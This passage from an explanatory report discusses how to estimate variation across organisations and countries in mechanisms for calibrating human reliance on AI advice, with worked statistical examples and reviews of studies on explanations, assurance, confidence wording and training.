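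Suppose eight invented organisations try the confidence display. Their mean gain in RSR is .10, with a standard error of .03, and τ is .08. RAIR doesn't change at any of them. Two questions then have quite different answers:

| Question | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What is the mean gain across such organisations? | .10 ± 1.96 × .03 | .04 to .16 |
| What gain might a ninth organisation get? | .10 ± 2.45 × √(.08² + .03²) | −.11 to .31 |

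The second range is a prediction interval, which includes the differences between organisations as well as the uncertainty about the mean. It uses 2.45 instead of 1.96 because eight sites give only a rough estimate of τ. The display clearly works on average, but on these figures there is about a one-in-seven chance that it would make a ninth organisation's handlers worse at resisting wrong advice. That organisation should run its own small trial before giving the display to everyone. If τ were .02 with the same standard error, the prediction interval would run from .01 to .19, and adopting the display without a trial would be much safer.

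Recruiting more organisations reduces the uncertainty about the mean more than recruiting more people in each. The example assumes that each organisation estimates its own gain with a standard error of about .03, which would take roughly 250 handlers if they resembled those in the earlier trial. Doubling the number of handlers in every organisation would reduce the standard error of the mean only from .030 to .029, while doubling the number of organisations would reduce it to .021.

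The model also helps a manager who wants to copy the most successful site. The site with the largest gain probably had some luck, so a better estimate of its true effect lies closer to the mean:

best estimate = μ + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (observed effect − μ)

where s is the standard error of that site's own result. If the best site reports a gain of .25 with an s of .03, the estimate is .23. If it has only 40 handlers and an s of about .07, the estimate falls to .18.

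Comparing sites that start from different levels requires one more adjustment, because an organisation with an RSR of .90 can't gain more than .10. Analysts can compare changes in the odds, which are the number of right answers kept for each one abandoned. A rise from .60 to .70 multiplies the odds by 1.56, and so does a rise from .90 to about .93. By that measure the display works equally well at both sites, although RSR rises by .10 at one and about .03 at the other.

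### What a few organisations can show

Eight organisations provide only eight observations of how effects differ, however many handlers take part. In the invented example, the true τ could plausibly be anywhere from .05 to .17. With three organisations and the same estimate, the range would be .03 to .53, and the prediction interval would run from −1.09 to 1.29. That interval includes every possible change in RSR, which can't change by more than 1 in either direction. Software may also report a τ of zero when there are only a few small sites, but this means only that the results differ no more than expected by chance.

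Results from two or three organisations can still disprove a claim that a mechanism works everywhere. Suppose the display raises RSR by .20 at home and .02 abroad, each with a standard error of .03. The difference of .18 is more than four times its standard error of .042, so the effects almost certainly differ. The companies can then look for the reason, for example by giving some foreign handlers more time per file and checking whether the display begins to help.

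Success in two or three organisations is weak evidence that a way of building trust will work in others. If a mechanism did harm in one organisation in five, three organisations chosen at random would all escape harm about half the time. Organisations that volunteer for a trial may also be better managed than the rest, which would make early successes even less representative.

### Trust in four companies

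After studying a university's invoice system, Müller and colleagues studied four companies that were each introducing a new information system. *Building trust in workplace information systems* covers 157 employees and four rounds of measurement. It concerns workplace information systems in general, so its results may not hold for AI that gives advice.

Trust rose steadily in some companies, stayed level in some and fell steadily in others. Employees in companies where it rose had better opinions of the system, the support they received, their chance to participate and the abilities of the people involved. But only the system's properties, such as reliability and usability, were associated with trust at every date the researchers examined.

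This is a reason to fix a poor system before spending money on a campaign to promote it. It is weaker as evidence that support is useless, because everyone in a company may receive much the same support, which leaves little variation to detect among colleagues, and a comparison between companies has only four cases. Support may also work by improving the system. In follow-up interviews, the strategies for building trust included customising systems and continuing to improve them, which is hard to do well without hearing from users.

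### Managers and the use of AI

A much larger study, *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), examines what employees say about their managers, using Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees from 2023 to early 2026. People who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI at least several times a week. Most other workplace practices had no link with frequent use once the analysis accounted for strategy. Trust in leadership still had a small link, with each one-unit increase in trust associated with a 1.6-point increase in frequent use.

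The direction of cause is uncertain, because using AI can give people more reason to find out what the strategy is. Makridis also followed people over time, including some who changed employer, which rules out explanations based on fixed traits such as a lifelong enthusiasm for technology. But people choose their new jobs, and a job with a clearer AI strategy may also have more tasks that suit AI.

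Frequent AI use went with slightly lower engagement at work where there was no clear strategy (−0.01 standard deviations) and with higher engagement where there was one (0.20). It went with higher burnout in both cases, but the link was weaker with a clear strategy (0.04) than without one (0.12). The paper's summary says that the link with burnout tends to change sign, but both of these figures are positive.

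None of these outcomes is appropriate reliance, so the panel gives organisations a reason to test whether clear guidance builds trust, but doesn't show that it would.

### Twelve countries and the limits of counting significant results

Some factors are linked to trust almost everywhere. Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, analysed responses from 11,259 people who used smart technology or AI. Each person answered a single question rating their trust in AI in general from 1 to 7.

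| What might predict trust in AI | Countries with a statistically significant link |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected to others through technology | 12 |
| Positive attitudes towards AI | 12 |
| Confidence in learning to use AI | 9 |
| Feeling in control when using technology | 4, one of them negative |
| Feeling competent with technology | 1 |

The two universal links are less informative than they look. A positive attitude towards AI is similar to trust in AI, so it is unsurprising that they go together. Feeling connected through technology also predicted trust in social media companies in all 12 countries, which suggests that it reflects a general goodwill towards technology. The example item for feeling connected is favourably worded, so people who tend to agree with statements could score higher on both connectedness and trust in every country.

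Counting significant results also exaggerates the differences between countries. Confidence in learning to use AI had a standardised coefficient of .10 among 340 people in Ireland and .07 among 1,312 people in Portugal, but only the Portuguese result was significant. The link may well be as strong in Ireland, where the sample was too small to confirm it. The model of site effects avoids this mistake because it compares the sizes of the effects and allows for the precision of each site's estimate.

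The difference between countries in how feeling in control relates to trust in AI is harder to dismiss. The coefficient was .24 in Ireland and −.09 in South Africa. Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest explanations such as Ireland's emphasis on self-expression and South Africans' lower exposure to AI at work, but warn against attributing a national result to any single factor. Another possible explanation is the wording of one item, which states that new technologies make the respondent do unwanted things. People who tend to agree with most statements would therefore appear both to lack control and to trust AI, which would produce a negative link wherever that habit is common.

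The survey didn't try to change anyone's trust, so even a link that holds in all 12 countries doesn't identify a way of building trust that works in all of them. An insurer that organised social events around its AI system, hoping to make handlers feel connected, would be testing a new idea.

### Culture as an explanation

Researchers often use culture to explain why trust in AI differs between countries. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) compared 38 countries and found that people tend to trust AI more in countries where they trust each other less (r = −.35). It proposes that AI substitutes for human decision-makers where people consider them untrustworthy. The correlation accounts for 12% of the variation in trust in AI between countries. With so few countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.60 to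 −.03.

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) found that trust in AI is lower in more democratic countries. Across 47 countries, a score five points higher on a ten-point democracy index was associated with 0.9 points less trust on a seven-point scale. Adjusting for factors including age, education, income and familiarity with AI reduced the difference to 0.2 points, which was no longer statistically significant. Democracy's links with acceptance of AI and with AI's perceived trustworthiness also shrank but remained significant.

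The full analysis has 11 explanatory variables for 47 countries, or about four countries per variable. Democracy, wealth, education and trust between people tend to go together, so an analysis of this size can't reliably separate them. Kiss and Rosa-García caution that the number of countries limits how many factors they can include, and that their results are correlations rather than causal effects.

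The two studies also don't confirm each other, because both take their figures on trust in AI from the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey. If translation or answering habits distort that survey's national averages, they distort both studies' results too.

Experiments on behaviour avoid rating scales. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had people play games for money with a human or an AI. In one game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share the gains, at 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player nothing. When an AI had trusted them, 56% of second players in Japan shared the gains, compared with 34% in the US. When a human had trusted them, 66% in Japan and 75% in the US shared, a difference that could be due to chance.

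The first player's decision is the one that requires trust, and 79% of first players in Japan trusted the AI, compared with 78% in the US. People often read such results as evidence that the Japanese trust AI more, but the countries differed in whether people took advantage of a cooperative machine, which is a matter of fairness. A claims handler decides whether to accept a recommendation, which is different from deciding whether to exploit a partner.

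The comparison also combined Japanese data from 2021 with an earlier American dataset, and the paper uses "culture" to mean only the country where people live. Because the experiment covered only two countries, it can't show which of the many differences between them is responsible. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) used a fuller design, running one standardised experiment, with money at stake, in 125 nationally representative samples containing over 50,000 people. It studied cooperation between people, but a similar design could estimate how much behaviour towards AI varies between countries.

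### Why country results don't describe people or firms

A correlation between countries can have the opposite sign from the correlation between people within them. Suppose two invented countries have these average ratings of trust in AI, from 1 to 7:

| | Trust in AI among people who trust others | Trust in AI among people who don't | Share who trust others | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
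| Country A | 5.2 | 4.8 | 20% | 4.88 |
| Country B | 3.8 | 3.4 | 70% | 3.68 |

Country B has more people who trust others and lower average trust in AI, consistent with the 38-country result. But within each country, people who trust others trust AI more than people who don't. In either country, an employer would be wrong to predict from the national pattern that its most trusting staff would be the most sceptical of AI.

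Firms also differ from their countries, because they select their staff, choose their systems and set their own rules. In the Copilot experiment, use varied widely among firms that had all volunteered to adopt the product early.

A gap between countries can also have causes other than culture. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries. Willingness to let AI act as a doctor, teacher, mental-health adviser or companion still differed by nearly 30 percentage points between countries after adjustment for personal factors such as anxiety and trust in online information. The remaining gap includes the effects of culture, regulation, experience with local services and the way people answer surveys.

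At the invented insurer, a foreign regulator might require a written reason for every refusal. Handlers abroad would then check refusals more carefully, and their higher RSR could look like a national habit of scepticism. A difference between sectors can also look like a national one if one country's data come mostly from hospitals and the other's from banks. To separate the effects of sector and country, researchers need data from at least two sectors in each country. If insurers in the two countries resemble each other more than they resemble hospitals in their own country, sector is probably the better explanation.

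The quality of the system is the easiest of these causes to overlook, because the same product can perform differently in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave the same multiple-choice questions to three models. GPT-4o answered 81% correctly in English and 76–78% in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. A small Llama model answered 59% correctly in English and 23% in German. If people in Germany trusted that small model less than people in the US did, its lower accuracy in German would make that sensible. These models are now old, but the comparison is worth repeating on any current system.

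### Which mechanisms have evidence from more than one setting

None of the studies below introduced one mechanism in several organisations and compared its effects on both RAIR and RSR. The review by Raees and Papangelis found that interventions helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Because those studies tested different interventions on different tasks, the counts can't show how much the effect of any one mechanism varies between organisations.

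**Explanations** have more evidence behind them than other ways of building trust, and much of it is about attitudes. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, discusses ten studies of explanations, many of which report that doctors trust a system more when it can explain its decisions. Other experiments measure whether people follow an AI's advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The most persuasive explanations seemed to have a smaller effect.

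The effect of an explanation depends on its form and on what other information people can see. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the AI to reach another result. Explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance, while those that gave a single value had no clear effect. But explanations with a range stopped helping when the researchers hid key facts about the case. An insurer that copies another company's explanations but shows its handlers less of the file may therefore not see the same effect.

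*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanations don't calibrate trust at all, because people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. It cites an experiment in which people coped best with wrong predictions in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The RAIR and RSR evidence described earlier supports a milder conclusion, since explanations often made people follow advice more and sometimes slightly improved their ability to tell good advice from bad. The paper recommends making people look for possible errors before they accept a recommendation. This is a promising candidate for a multi-site trial, but the time it takes could differ greatly between a quiet office and a busy one.

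**Assurance** tells users how thoroughly someone has tested a system. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI. Horowitz and Kahn expected people to rely more on an aid described as having more testing and training, and found that the description did affect decisions. This is the widest experiment on any of these mechanisms, but an average over nine countries doesn't show that the effect was the same in each. A description can also change reliance whether or not it is true. Assurance can help users rely on systems appropriately only if systems with better test results are also better at the users' own task.

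When a system **displays confidence** in words, there is direct evidence against simply copying the approach from one organisation to another. Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Participants saw a difficult geography question and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on confidently worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. In Japanese they were also more willing than in English to rely on openings that expressed doubt.

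The same people answered in both languages, so differences between Japanese and American participants can't explain the result. A company that translates "I think" word for word may remove much of the warning. Percentages might avoid that problem, but a company would need to test whether handlers working in each language respond to them the same way.

The evidence for **training** is only suggestive. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 similar members of the public from the nine-country study on the aircraft task. The cadets' reliance on the AI was better calibrated. Military education and teaching about AI may explain the difference, but West Point selects its students, so the groups weren't randomly assigned. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and they did so about two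 years after the public, when AI was far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause.

The nine-country experiment also found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, while those with somewhat more tended to rely on it too much. This tendency levelled off among the most experienced. The experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show how one person changes during a course. Still, a short introduction to AI might make cautious handlers overconfident, so RSR is worth measuring afterwards.

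| Mechanism | Widest evidence | Main outcome | Support for its working in different places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Many separate experiments | Trust and following advice | Often increase following; effect on appropriate reliance varies |
| Assurance | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Following advice | Affects reliance on average; may not make it more appropriate |
| Confidence in words | Bilingual speakers, four languages | Choosing to rely | Effect differs between languages |
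| Better system properties | One university and four companies | Trust | Consistent link, but no experiment |
| Training | Cadets compared with the public | Changing answers after advice | One comparison without random assignment |
| Clear AI strategy | Over 30,000 employees in one country | Frequency of use | Association only |

The people who use a system can matter as much as the country or company. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, reported significantly different results from those of an earlier study in which novices sorted pictures into art periods. This is another reason to be cautious about the many experiments that used novices.

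Experts may start out relying on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' average performance, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. An explanation that makes people follow advice more often could help those radiologists but harm a team that already accepts nearly all the advice it gets.

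This could produce a large τ even if the mechanism changed people's willingness to follow advice by the same amount everywhere. Each site in a trial should therefore measure RAIR and RSR before the mechanism starts, and the analysts should decide in advance to test whether its effect on accuracy depends on those starting levels. With only eight organisations, they can test at most one or two such explanations, because if they try twenty, some will appear to fit by chance.
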